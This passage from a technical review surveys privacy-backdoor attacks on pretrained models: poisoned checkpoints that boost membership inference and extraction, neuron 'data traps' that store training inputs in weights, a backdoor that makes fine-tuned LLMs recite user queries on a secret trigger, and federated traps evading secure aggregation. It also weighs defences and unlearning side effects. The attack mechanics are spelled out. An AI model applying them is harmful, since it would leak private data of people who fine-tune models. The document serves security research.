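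The paper calls the change in perplexity caused by poisoning negligible, which is true in most of its tests. For fully fine-tuned Llama-2 on news, perplexity rose only from 16.00 to between 16.02 and 16.27. On the personal-data set, however, it rose about 20%, from 9.15 to about 11. The attack also reached its highest membership scores on that set, so the poisoned Llama-2 that leaked most was also noticeably worse at predicting text.

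The attack can work without damaging the model much. GPT-Neo's perplexity on personal data rose only from 19.68 to 19.74, while its TPR at 1% FPR more than doubled. A user might not notice the damage to Llama-2 either, because a perplexity of 11 looks unremarkable unless they have also fine-tuned a clean copy from another source to compare it with.

Rashid and colleagues conclude that the attack can get past all loss-based detection measures, but their evidence doesn't support this. They measured average loss on held-out text but didn't test a detector that looks for unusual losses on particular kinds of record.

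### Tests with differential privacy

Rashid and colleagues also tested the attack against differential privacy, a form of training that limits how much any one record can affect the result. A smaller epsilon (ε) means a tighter limit, and an infinite epsilon means no limit. The poisoned rows for membership use character noise.

| Measure | ε = 10 | ε = 50 | ε = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, clean, loss threshold | 50.6% | 51.6% | 68.2% |
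| AUC, poisoned, auxiliary non-members | 53.3% | 54.5% | 75.2% |
| AUC, poisoned, change from original model | 61.2% | 64.0% | 86.2% |
| Texts extracted, clean | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Texts extracted, poisoned | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| Perplexity, clean | 101.1 | 96.8 | 67.5 |

At an epsilon of 10, the clean checkpoint's AUC was close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the best attack on the poisoned checkpoint reached 61.2%. But the clean figure used the loss threshold and the poisoned figure used the change-based rule. The change-based rule had a higher AUC in all the earlier tests, even on clean checkpoints, so it may account for some of the 10.6-point difference. The table has no clean result for the change-based rule, so we can't separate its effect from that of the poisoning.

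The auxiliary rule gives a fairer comparison because it ranks records much as the loss threshold does. With it, poisoning added only about 3 points at an epsilon of 10 or 50. At a 1% false-positive rate, the auxiliary rule found 3.2% of members at an epsilon of 10, compared with 2.6% for the clean baseline. The change-based rule found only 1.4%, barely better than guessing. Differential privacy removed most of the attacker's ability to identify individual members with confidence.

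The number of texts the publisher extracted also fell sharply, from 19 when epsilon was infinite to five at an epsilon of 50 and four at an epsilon of 10. With the clean checkpoint, the publisher extracted none at either finite epsilon. A difference of four or five texts out of 500 could arise by chance, so it is weak evidence that poisoning helps extraction under differential privacy.

Differential privacy raised perplexity on the clean checkpoint by 43% at an epsilon of 50 and by 50% at an epsilon of 10. Rashid and colleagues conclude that it makes the model almost unusable, and therefore doubt its value as a defence. That conclusion is based on one implementation and one set-up. They don't name the model or dataset, but the perplexity without differential privacy, 67.5, is closest to their results for GPT-Neo on news. Better-chosen training settings might preserve more accuracy.

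### No replication, and one related test

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a test of the attack on models newer than Llama-2 (2023) and GPT-Neo (2021). Rashid and colleagues give a single figure for each configuration, without showing how much the results vary between training runs. Poisoning increased leakage on both models and both datasets, so that broad pattern is more trustworthy than any one number.

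The closest later test is in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026). They also used gradient ascent on near-copies of private text, but did so while the victim's model was training on the real text. For a training sentence giving Alice's social security number, they made 100 copies with random numbers in place of hers. Training then lowered the loss on the real sentence and raised it on the copies, so the true number became much more probable than its alternatives.

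Mamun and colleagues tested the attack on nine language models, including Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Llama-2 with 13 billion, using 100 secrets for each model. When given the words before a secret, the models assigned a probability above 50% to at most 1% of the secrets without the attack and at least 99% with it. The Llama models used LoRA, which did not protect them from the attack.

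These results support the idea that unlearning a record's near-copies makes a model memorize the record itself. They don't show that the effect lasts if the unlearning stops before fine-tuning begins, as it would have to for a publisher who can only interfere before release. The attacker in this version must change how the victim's training run calculates its loss, which takes far more control than a publisher has. That difference may also explain why LoRA weakened one attack and not the other, though the two studies also used different data and training lengths.

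Mamun and colleagues also report a way around differential privacy. They tested it on a small GPT-2 model with one secret number, which the model never produced directly under differentially private training. They then scored candidate numbers by how sharply the loss rose when they altered a few digits. The true number ranked first only in runs with so little noise that epsilon was infinite, which gives no privacy guarantee. At an epsilon of 10, the true number ranked in the top 100 but not the top 50, and the model's validation loss was 4.81, compared with 0.71 in the run with the least noise.

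## Other ways to build a checkpoint that leaks fine-tuning data

A publisher can make a checkpoint leak without unlearning. Three groups independently published other designs in the spring of 2024, a few months before Rashid and colleagues released their attack, and a fourth group followed in 2025. In all of these designs, the user's fine-tuning causes the leak, and the user never runs unlearning. The designs differ in what the publisher must know before release and in what leaks, which ranges from a yes-or-no answer about one record to the full text of thousands of records.

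### Shifting the loss on target records

Wen and colleagues have the publisher train the checkpoint on two sets of data at once. One is the challenge set, and the other is ordinary data that keeps the model useful. For image models, the publisher minimizes

α × (average loss on ordinary data) − (1 − α) × (average loss on the challenge set)

The minus sign means that training raises the loss on the challenge set. This is gradient ascent again, applied to the exact records instead of noisy copies. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how the publisher balances the two losses, whereas Rashid and colleagues cap the ordinary loss.

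The image experiments used CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions and that users often fine-tune to sort pictures into categories. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, poisoning raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 18.8% to 50.3% and the AUC from 74.4% to 93.2%. On two collections of small images, the TPR rose from 2.6% to 13.1% for CIFAR-10 and from 5.9% to 16.4% for CIFAR-100. The fine-tuned models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

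Raising the loss brought no comparable gain on language models, so Wen and colleagues reversed the sign:

α × (average loss on ordinary data) + (1 − α) × (average loss on the challenge set)

The publisher now makes the model memorize every candidate record before release. Fine-tuning refreshes the model's memory of the records in the user's data, and the model gradually forgets the others. Suppose two similar patient letters both have a loss of 0.3 per token at release (the figures here are invented). After fine-tuning, the letter in the user's data (the member) might have a loss of 0.2, and the other letter (the non-member) a loss of 1.5. Most of the gap comes from the non-member's loss going up.

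Nobody has settled why the two kinds of model need opposite signs. The first version of Wen and colleagues' paper suggested that language models can't easily reach such high losses. The version published at the NeurIPS conference drops this explanation, suggests instead that the two kinds of model may memorize differently, and leaves the question to later work.

For the main language test, Wen and colleagues inserted personal-data records from Ai4Privacy, ten copies of each, into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo on it. Poisoning raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 4.9% to 87.4%, and the AUC from 86.0% to 99.5%. These are averages over five runs, and the standard errors are too small for chance variation between runs to explain the gain. The loss on ordinary text after fine-tuning was 3.19 with or without poisoning. On simpler records that the researchers generated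 from fake names, addresses and phone numbers, poisoning raised the TPR from 24.2% to 96.3%.

Their medical result is less certain. They inserted invented diagnoses into real hospital notes and fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a model for clinical text. Poisoning raised the TPR from 56.0% to 91.0% in the NeurIPS version of the paper, and from 2.4% to 93.3% in the first version. The poisoned checkpoint's TPR is similar in both versions, but the clean one's is very different, so it is hard to tell how much of the leak came from the poisoning.

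The user's own choices changed the Ai4Privacy result a great deal:

| What the user does | TPR at 1% FPR, clean | TPR at 1% FPR, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Full fine-tuning with random noise added to the word vectors | 4.8% | 72.5% |
| LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Full fine-tuning, then compression to 8 bits per weight | 4.9% | 69.6% |
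| Full fine-tuning, then compression to 4 bits per weight | 4.5% | 15.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, with a service that shows only the five likeliest tokens | 2.8% | 44.8% |

Fine-tuning with 4-bit QLoRA reduced the poisoned checkpoint's leakage to the level of a clean checkpoint after full fine-tuning, but the loss on ordinary text was higher (3.43 against 3.19). Hiding most of the token probabilities only halved the attack's success, though a service might hide them anyway for commercial reasons.

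Wen and colleagues also tested the attack on personal-data records that the publisher had not targeted. It still found 66.4% of the members among them at a 1% false-positive rate. (The paper prints 0.664%, but the neighbouring figures have the same misplaced decimal point.) About three-quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on the publisher having the particular record before release. The paper doesn't explain why, but the poisoning may have taught the model what such records look like, leaving it little to learn during fine-tuning except the details of each one.

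### Why the rerun gave a weaker result

When Rashid and colleagues reran this attack on news abstracts, the poisoned checkpoint leaked no more than a clean one. They argue that lowering the loss on the whole challenge set makes the model overfit non-members as well as members. This is true by design when the checkpoint is released, but the attack depends on the model forgetting the non-members afterwards, and the two research teams gave it very different opportunities to do so.

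In Wen and colleagues' test, the personal records were scattered through Wikipedia text, so most training steps had nothing to do with them, and the model's memory of a record that the user didn't have could fade. In the news test, every training step used another news abstract, which may have kept the loss low on all abstracts, including the non-members. In the example of the two invented letters, the non-member's loss might end at 0.5 instead of 1.5, too close to the member's 0.2 to tell them apart reliably.

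Repetition probably mattered too. With ten copies of each record, the model trains on each member ten times per pass, while Rashid and colleagues used a single copy by default. The rerun also used a model about 56 times larger and stopped training early to limit overfitting. Neither group varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know which of them weakened the attack. These differences also make it unsafe to rank the two attacks by their best results. Wen and colleagues' TPR of 87.4%, with ten copies of each record and a small model, doesn't show that their method is stronger than one that reached 61.6% on Llama-2.

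### PreCurious

Both bounded unlearning and the method from Wen and colleagues start with the candidate records, or at least their opening words. *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement. The publisher has only an auxiliary dataset of texts that are the same kind as the user's but share no records with them. To target a hospital, for example, the publisher could use another hospital's notes. The attacker still needs a particular person's record to test whether it was in the data, but only after the user has opened the service.

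If the publisher trains the checkpoint on texts similar to the user's records, the model learns most of what those records have in common before the user begins. Nearly all of the user's training then goes into the details of individual records. The basic form of the poisoning is therefore ordinary fine-tuning on the auxiliary dataset, for four passes in the main tests.

This works if the user trains for a fixed number of passes. A user who stops once the model is good enough would stop sooner with this head start, and the model might leak less. For that case, Liu and colleagues instead make the checkpoint worse at the user's kind of text by shrinking some of the weights in its attention layers (the parts of the network that relate words to one another). The user then has to train on the records more times to reach the same quality. The publisher can influence how the user decides when to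 stop by recommending settings in the model's instructions, as honest publishers do.

The basic version of PreCurious works without knowing which weights the user will train. Wen et al. and Rashid et al. both describe PreCurious as relying on extra knowledge of how the user will fine-tune, but that applies only to some variants.

The main tests used the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 with adapters, small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model. The comparison with the clean model is fair because the attacker in that case also had a reference model trained on the auxiliary data.

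| Fine-tuning data | AUC, clean | AUC, poisoned | TPR at 1% FPR, clean | TPR at 1% FPR, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron company emails | 81.2% | 92.9% | 8.5% | 16.2% |
| PubMed medical texts | 75.3% | 99.6% | 11.5% | 92.3% |
| Penn Treebank financial texts | 70.1% | 99.8% | 16.6% | 96.9% |

In Liu and colleagues' best-known result, the TPR at a false-positive rate of 0.01% rose 8-fold on Enron, 131-fold on PubMed and 36-fold on Penn Treebank. The published percentages fit test sets of only about 670, 2,100 and 350 members, with similar numbers of non-members. These figures, like the 0.1% ones for bounded unlearning, therefore give the share of members found before the first false positive. On Enron, the number of emails correctly identified as members rose from about 2 to about 16. The increases on the other two datasets are too large to be due to chance, from 0.5% to 68% of members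 on PubMed and from 2.6% to 93% on Penn Treebank.

LoRA gave much less protection here than against bounded unlearning. With LoRA, poisoning raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 3.1% to 17.4% on Enron, from 26.6% to 52.7% on PubMed and from 36.7% to 98.0% on Penn Treebank. The 20 passes over the data may partly explain the difference, since Rashid and colleagues allowed at most five.

The attacker gets most of this advantage from comparing the fine-tuned model with the checkpoint it started from. With a plain loss threshold, a milder version of the poisoning raised the AUC on Enron only from 55.0% to 55.3%. An outsider who queries the service without a suitable reference model would therefore learn little. But if the checkpoint is public, anyone who knows where the user got it can download it to use as the reference.

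Testing the model's quality won't expose the basic version, because the poisoning improves quality. On Enron, perplexity after fine-tuning was lower with the poisoned checkpoint (17.2) than with the clean one (19.8). A company that adapts a model to medical text and shares it in good faith does almost exactly what this attacker does. People who fine-tune that model could leak more of their data, and no one could tell from the weights whether the publisher intended it.

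Liu and colleagues tested the attack against several common precautions. Removing repeated passages from the fine-tuning data reduced the leak, but even when they removed many, the poisoned checkpoint leaked more than a clean one trained on the untouched data. Strong weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting, didn't stop the attack either. Differential privacy worked far better against membership inference. At an epsilon of 1, the AUC on Penn Treebank was 54.8% with the poisoned checkpoint and 52.1% with the clean one.

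A separate extraction test recovered three email addresses from the Enron data at an epsilon of only 0.05, and none with the clean checkpoint. The publisher in that test had a copy of the user's fine-tuning texts with only the secrets masked. Liu and colleagues were considering organisations that release such "de-identified" datasets and later train on the originals. The result is more useful as a warning to those organisations than as an estimate of what an ordinary publisher could do.

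### Data traps

The attacks described so far are statistical. They make members look different from non-members, or make the model more likely to output a memorized text. In *Privacy Backdoors: Stealing Data with Corrupted Pretrained Models*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) instead alter a few of the network's units, which they call data traps, so that each one stores a complete training example in its weights.

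#### How a unit stores its input

A common type of unit takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive:

h = max(0, w·x + b)

If w·x + b is negative, the output is zero and stays zero when w or b changes slightly. The gradient is then zero too, and training leaves the unit alone. If the sum is positive, the unit is active, and the loss depends on its weights. Let g be the rate at which the loss rises as h rises. Increasing one weight by a tiny amount increases h by that amount times the matching input, while increasing the bias increases h by exactly that amount. So

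∇w L = g x  and  ∇b L = g

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels g and returns the input x. The publisher never sees the gradients, but knows the original weights and can compare them with the final ones. An ordinary training step subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η, which gives

(w_after − w_before) / (b_after − b_before) = (−η g x) / (−η g) = x

The publisher doesn't need to know the learning rate, the loss or the label of the example.

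In a small example with invented numbers, a trap has weights (0.5, 0.4) and a bias of −0.3, and the input is (0.2, 0.7). The sum is 0.10 + 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.08, so the trap is active. If ηg is 0.5, the step subtracts (0.10, 0.35) from the weights and 0.5 from the bias. The new weights are (0.40, 0.05) and the new bias is −0.8. The publisher divides the change in the weights, (−0.10, −0.35), by the change in the bias, −0.5, and recovers the input, (0.2, 0.7).

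#### Why the trap has to close

Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps. If several inputs activate the same unit, their updates add up, and the division returns

(g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + …) / (g₁ + g₂ + …)

which is a weighted average of the inputs. If the trap in the example also captured (0.9, 0.1) with the same g, the publisher would recover (0.55, 0.40), which matches neither record. Earlier attacks of this kind targeted federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model and send their updates to a server. That server sees updates as they arrive, before later ones can blur them. A publisher who sees only the final weights needs the trap to store one input and then stop.

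After the trap has captured an input x̂, its sum for any later input x is

w_after·x + b_after = (w_before·x + b_before) − η g (x̂·x + 1)

If all inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, x̂·x can't be negative, and the bracket is at least 1. If g is also positive and large enough, the expression is below zero for every input. The unit then never becomes active again, its gradient stays at zero, and the stored record survives to the end of training. In the example, the largest possible sum after the capture is 0.40 + 0.05 − 0.8 = −0.35, so the unit stays inactive.

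#### How many traps succeed

Whether g is positive depends partly on luck. Feng and Tramèr assume that the user is training a classifier with C classes, and that the user adds a new final layer with random weights. Let v₁ to v_C be the weights that carry the trap's signal to the C classes. The publisher amplifies that signal by a large factor A, so that it drowns out the rest of the model whenever the trap is active. The gradient is then

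g = A × Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ) vᵢ

where sᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Since the trap's signal dominates, the model puts almost all the probability on class j, the class with the largest weight. The sum is then close to v_j − v_correct. If class j is wrong, this is positive, because v_j is the largest weight, and the amplification makes g large. The trap closes. If class j happens to be correct, the two terms nearly cancel and leave a slightly negative value, so the trap stays open and goes on collecting inputs.

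The final layer is random, so class j is correct with a probability of about 1/C. Each trap therefore closes with a probability of 1 − 1/C, and k traps should capture about

k (1 − 1/C)

inputs. (One sentence in the paper gives 1 − 1/C as the chance of failure, but the derivation shows that it is the chance of success.) With 64 traps and 10 classes, the expected number is 64 × 0.9 = 57.6. If the traps succeed or fail independently, the count will usually be between 53 and 62. With 1,000 classes, almost all 64 would close.

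This estimate also assumes that exactly one record opens each trap. The publisher controls this by setting the unit's bias, which determines the share p of training inputs that would activate the unit. With D records and batches of size B, p should be above 1/D, because otherwise no record may ever open the trap. It should also be far below 1/B, because otherwise two records in the same batch may open the trap together and get mixed. For 10,000 records in batches of 32, p can be anywhere from 0.01% to somewhat below 3%, a range wide enough that the publisher needs only a rough idea of the user's data to set the bias.

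#### What the traps recovered

Feng and Tramèr put 64 traps into a small image classifier and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes. Most of the recovered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals. Some traps failed in the two expected ways: they never closed, or they held a blend of two pictures.

Traps were much harder to build in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Transformers process a sentence token by token, so a simple trap would catch single words from many different sentences. Feng and Tramèr built groups of traps that all respond to the same sentence, with each trap responding to one position in it. They also had to reserve part of the model's capacity for the traps' signals. They recovered whole questions, such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?", from BERT, an older language model, after it was fine-tuned to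 sort questions by type. The recovered questions sometimes had a few stray words at the end. They also recovered recognizable grey-scale pictures from an image transformer.

The poisoned models were less accurate than clean ones. Traps that fail to close can ruin a transformer's training, so the researchers used fewer traps than classes and reported only runs in which the model still worked. They assumed that the user trains all the weights, and left LoRA to later work. Under LoRA, traps in the original weights would record nothing. The derivation also assumes that the user adds a new classification layer, which people fine-tuning a model to write text don't usually do.

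The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights to read a trap directly. Feng and Tramèr recovered a picture from a small classifier without access to the weights, using fewer than 10,000 queries, but they had to feed the model arbitrary numbers instead of real pictures. Membership inference is easier, because the attacker can build a unit that only one chosen record activates and later check whether the model's response to that record has changed. Feng and Tramèr also used such units to test how tight differential privacy's guarantees are.

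### Reciting the user's queries on request

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, studied the most common kind of fine-tuning for chatbots, which trains on pairs of queries and responses. In their attack, the model's publisher trains it before release to repeat queries from its training data when given a secret instruction. The model keeps this ability after a user fine-tunes it, but now it repeats the user's queries.

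Zhang and colleagues explain how a model can learn to recite data it hasn't yet seen. A model trained on queries also learns how likely any given text is to be a query. This knowledge normally doesn't appear in its output, because the model writes responses and not queries. In their account, the backdoor is a shortcut from the secret instruction to that knowledge, and fine-tuning updates the knowledge but leaves the shortcut in place. To check this, they compared the words a model produced on request after "Please" with the words that followed "Please" in the queries it had learned. The KL divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

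A stolen query can matter more than a stolen response. If a clinic trains a model to summarize patient notes, the queries contain the notes. Good queries can also be the costly part of a company's dataset, since anyone who has them can get responses from another model.

#### How much came out

The tests used four models, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion, and two fine-tuning datasets of 5,000 examples each. The attacker asks the model for queries that begin with a particular word. An attacker who knows nothing about the user's data can try common first words from public datasets. The 50 most common words covered 88.5% of the queries in one dataset and 96.4% in the other. Without knowledge of the data, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word. It recovered up to 94.9% on the largest model when the attacker knew all the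 opening words and how many queries began with each.

Both figures measure how much of the dataset appeared anywhere in a large collection of replies. In the 76.3% setting, the attacker collected 2,000 replies for each of 50 opening words, or 100,000 in all. In the 94.9% setting, the attacker collected 200 replies for every query in the dataset, or about a million in all. Many replies were wrong. Zhang and colleagues scored each reply by how much of it matched a real query from the first word on, and the average score was mostly between 20% and 50%. An attacker who doesn't have the dataset must work out which replies are genuine, and the best clue is that memorized queries tend to recur. Clean models recited much less of the dataset. With the backdoor, a smaller sample of replies from the 7-billion-parameter model recovered 39.6% of the queries, compared with 9.1% without it.

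Pretraining is unlikely to explain the leak, although one of the datasets, Dolly, is public and might have been in the models' pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned checkpoint on Dolly again but computed the loss only on the responses, so the model wasn't trained to predict the queries. The average match fell from 29.8% to 5.2%. If the model had memorized Dolly during pretraining, it should still have produced the queries.

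The backdoor didn't reduce the models' scores on general tests. Zhang and colleagues also showed that a publisher can plant a second, harmless-looking response to a nonsense word and use it to recognize services built on the checkpoint. This method identified the models correctly, and the expected reply came back in 99% of attempts on the Qwen model and 81% on the Llama model.

#### Defences that Zhang and colleagues tried

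**Asking the model to recite.** A suspicious user could ask a downloaded model, in their own words, for its training queries. When the publisher's secret instruction was in plain English, such a request recovered 26.7% of the queries from the poisoned model and 4.6% from the clean one. But a publisher can use a meaningless string as the instruction instead. The user's request then recovered only 6.2%, while the publisher's own instruction still recovered 35.9%.

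More fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor instead of erasing it, because the model memorized the queries better with each pass. Recitation improved for seven or eight passes and then levelled off.

LoRA barely changed the average match, which was 30.6% instead of 29.8% on the Qwen model and 40.0% instead of 43.3% on the Llama model. Compressing the fine-tuned model to 8 bits per weight didn't help either.

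Adding 1,000 safety-training examples of refusing harmful requests raised the share of recitation requests that the Llama model declined from 1.8% to 11.9%. The attacker could ask more often and discard the refusals.

**Differential privacy** stopped the recitation. On a dataset of mathematics problems, the average match fell from 50.9% to about 1% at every epsilon from 4 to 100. But the model's accuracy on new problems also fell, from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, and training took about 1.5 times as much time and memory. An epsilon of 100 is a very weak privacy guarantee, so such a large loss of accuracy at that setting suggests that better training settings might do less damage.

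Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences is satisfactory, but their test with Dolly suggests an easy one. Computing the loss only on the responses brought recitation below the level of a clean model trained in the usual way, which had an average match of 13.4%. They present this result as showing a condition for the attack to work, not as a defence, and they don't report how the change affects the model's quality. The popular Hugging Face training library they used computes the loss on everything by default, so a user has to change the setting. The change protects only the queries, and it can't help a user who trains on plain documents, which have no separate responses.

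### Traps in federated fine-tuning

Hospitals that can't share records sometimes fine-tune a model together through federated learning. *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a malicious server can extend data traps to this setting. The attack, NeuroImprint, puts the traps in the adapter that the server sends out for training and leaves the base model unchanged.

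Most people train language models with Adam, which scales each update using earlier gradients, so the simple division no longer returns the exact input. Shi and colleagues design each trap to activate only within a narrow band of values, so that ideally only one record ever activates it and no earlier gradients interfere. Even then, Adam's first update keeps little more than the sign of each gradient, and the recovered text is only approximate.

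They tested four language models, from BERT to Llama 3.2, and report recovering 59% to 79% of the records, although one combination of model and dataset yielded 53%. With plain gradient descent, the recovered texts were nearly identical to the originals. With the Adam variant, similar words replaced many of the original ones, but names and facts often survived. The server could also get around secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of all participants' updates, by sending working traps to one participant and inactive ones to the rest.

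The publisher of an ordinary checkpoint would find this attack hard to copy, because the server supplies a module with its own activation function. That amounts to new code, whereas the other attacks can change only the weights. In the main tests, each participant made a single pass over 800 records, in 16 steps with batches of 50. A user who makes several passes would send every record through the traps several times.

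### How the designs compare

The table compares these attacks with bounded unlearning. Attacks that require less prior knowledge usually require something else instead, such as the fine-tuned weights, a large number of queries, or a particular training method.

| Attack | Access after fine-tuning | Knowledge or conditions needed | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded unlearning (Rashid and colleagues) | Loss values for membership, text replies for extraction | Candidate records, or their opening words | Whether a candidate was in the data; the rest of some records |
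| Shifted loss (Wen and colleagues) | Loss values or token probabilities | Candidate records and some ordinary data | Whether a candidate was in the data, including similar records not targeted |
| PreCurious (Liu and colleagues) | Loss values for membership, text replies for extraction | Texts of the same kind as the user's; for some variants, how the user trains or stops | Whether a record was in the data; some passages |
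| Data traps (Feng and Tramèr) | The final weights, or many unusual queries to a small model | A rough idea of the inputs; a user who trains all the weights of a classifier | Complete inputs, about one for each trap that closes |
| Recited queries (Zhang and colleagues) | Text replies, in very large numbers | Nothing about the records, though opening words help; a user who computes the loss on queries | Complete queries, but not responses |
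| NeuroImprint (Shi and colleagues) | The weight updates sent to the server | Texts similar to the participants'; control of the adapter | Complete texts, exact or approximate |

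## How a user's own unlearning can expose deleted and retained records

In the experiments described so far, the user never deleted anything. Real users sometimes have to, and a deletion can leak data even if the checkpoint they downloaded was clean. (Whether a malicious publisher could plan for such leaks is a separate question.)

These leaks have three causes. A deletion changes the training data, which can leave some of the remaining records easier to identify. An approximate method also edits the weights directly, which can have side effects. An attacker who has seen the model before and after the deletion can also learn from the difference. Exact retraining avoids the side effects of editing but doesn't prevent the other two kinds of leak.

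### Removing some records can expose others

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested whether removing the records that a membership attack identifies most easily makes a dataset safer. They used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Their attack, LiRA, learns how models' confidence on a particular image differs depending on whether they trained on it. They trained 200,000 models, each on a random half of the images, and recorded how often the attack was right about each image. Then they removed the 5,000 most exposed images, many of them odd or mislabelled, and repeated the experiment with the other 45,000.

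| Images attacked | Images available for training | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less exposed | All 50,000 | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000 | Only those 45,000 | 0.6% |

Removing the 5,000 images made the attack only about two times weaker. It should have become 15 times weaker if the removal had no effect on the other images, so the removal was over six times less effective than expected. Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed records uncovers another.

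The percentages obscure the difference between the total leak and the risk to each person. A model trained on half of the original images has 25,000 members, and the attack finds about 375 of them, but only about 22 of those are images that stay after the removal. After the removal, a model has 22,500 members and the attack finds about 135. Fewer images leak in total, but those that stayed are about six times as exposed as before.

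Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Measurement noise was not the cause, since 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same across two separate sets of 100,000 models. The smaller dataset was not the cause either, because removing 5,000 random images changed almost nothing. The researchers also considered whether a model has limited room for memorizing, and whether the removal had freed some of it. They replaced the removed images with 5,000 unrelated ones that had random labels, which a model can only memorize. The new images gave the remaining ones very little protection.

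The risk of exposure seems to depend on how similar the removed records are to the ones that stay. Suppose a hospital has letters about two patients with the same rare disease. A model trained on both predicts each fairly well, and would do so even if one were missing, so an attacker can't easily tell whether either was in the data. If the hospital deletes one, the other becomes unusual and much easier to identify.

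The image experiments fit this account. For ten of the newly exposed images, removing all 5,000 others raised the attack's accuracy from 71% to 90% on average. Removing just the 25 images with the most influence on each target raised it to about 82%, more than half of the full increase. The same procedure raised accuracy less for ten randomly chosen images (from 67% to 71%) and for ten images that had been almost perfectly safe (from 51% to 57%).

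An attacker who can get chosen records deleted could expose a particular person's record by removing the ones that hide it. Carlini and colleagues raise this possibility, but the attack is hard in practice because the attacker must know which records to remove and have the right to request their deletion. Even without an attacker, a privacy test applies only to the dataset the model had at the time, so a record that looks safe at launch may not be safe after other people have withdrawn theirs.

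### The same effect in a language model

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) looked for the onion effect in text. They inserted real email addresses from Enron's archive into Wikipedia articles, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the articles. They then gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages and searched its replies for addresses from the training data. The base model had produced none of these addresses when given the same prompts.

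Next, they removed every address the model had produced and fine-tuned the base model again on the remaining data, which is exact unlearning. Given the same prompts, the new model produced addresses that the first model had not. The researchers removed those too and repeated the process until, after four rounds of removal and retraining, the prompts produced no more addresses.

The final model was not necessarily safe, because these tests used greedy decoding. When Borkar and colleagues sampled from the 40 most likely tokens instead, the same number of prompts produced up to 800 times as many addresses. They also found that the addresses exposed in later rounds had been close to being exposed from the start. These addresses were already more predictable to the first model than addresses that never appeared.

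In a second version of the experiment, the researchers removed a random 10% of the addresses instead of the ones that had leaked, and new addresses leaked again. In the image study, removing a random tenth of the data made almost no difference, but Carlini and colleagues measured the share of all images the attack could identify, while Borkar and colleagues looked for particular addresses that had not leaked before. Both results can hold because a model can leak about as much as its predecessor while leaking different people's data.

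Retraining a model might also cause new leaks even when nothing has been deleted. To check, Borkar and colleagues trained five new models on the complete data. The models trained after a removal always leaked more distinct addresses than these five did. However, the five appear to have shared the original's starting weights and data order, so they differed from it only through small hardware effects. A removal changes training more than that. The researchers joined all the text and cut it into blocks of 128 tokens, so removing an address shifts the boundaries of every later block. Some of the new leaks, especially after random removal, may come from these shifted boundaries. A stricter control would retrain on the full data in a new order.

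Deletion still probably reduces total leakage. In a related experiment, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned models on growing shares of the addresses. A model trained on half of them leaked 57 addresses under random sampling, and one trained on all of them leaked 283. In 41 of 45 comparisons, adding more addresses also made the existing ones easier to extract. As with the images, deleting data helps on average but can increase the risk to particular people whose data remains.

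### Side effects of editing the weights

Approximate unlearning adds risks of its own. Many methods combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retained records. This training limits the damage that gradient ascent does to the model's usefulness, but it also gives the model more chances to memorize those records.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, measured the effect on image classifiers. They trained 256 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and had each one unlearn 40 sets of 200 images, all from the same class. They used a version of LiRA to estimate, before and after unlearning, how likely each retained image was to be a member of the training set. With NegGrad+, which runs gradient ascent on the forget set while training normally on the retained records, the attack became stronger on nearly 70% of the retained images.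 With two newer methods, the figure was over half.

The result for NegGrad+ is more convincing than the other two. If unlearning only shifted each estimate up or down at random, about half of the images would look more exposed afterwards, so "over half" is weak evidence of harm. These shares also don't measure how much more exposed each image became. Hayes and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra training on retained records. That is plausible, but they didn't test retained records in a language model.

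Such extra training on retained records might expose an email address that the model didn't reveal before, if those records contain similar names. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on text with email addresses and saved it at regular intervals. They found 177 cases in which the model didn't reproduce an address right after training on it but did so later. When they removed later text containing similar names and repeated the training, all but 10 of the 177 stayed hidden. They leave approximate unlearning to later work.

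Unlearning can also fail to protect the people whose records it was supposed to remove. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones: random strings, invented private facts and false answers. They then made the model unlearn one of the three planted groups at a time. When they did this by training it further on the other data, their attack still distinguished the deleted facts and false answers from text the model had never seen, and its accuracy stayed above 80%.

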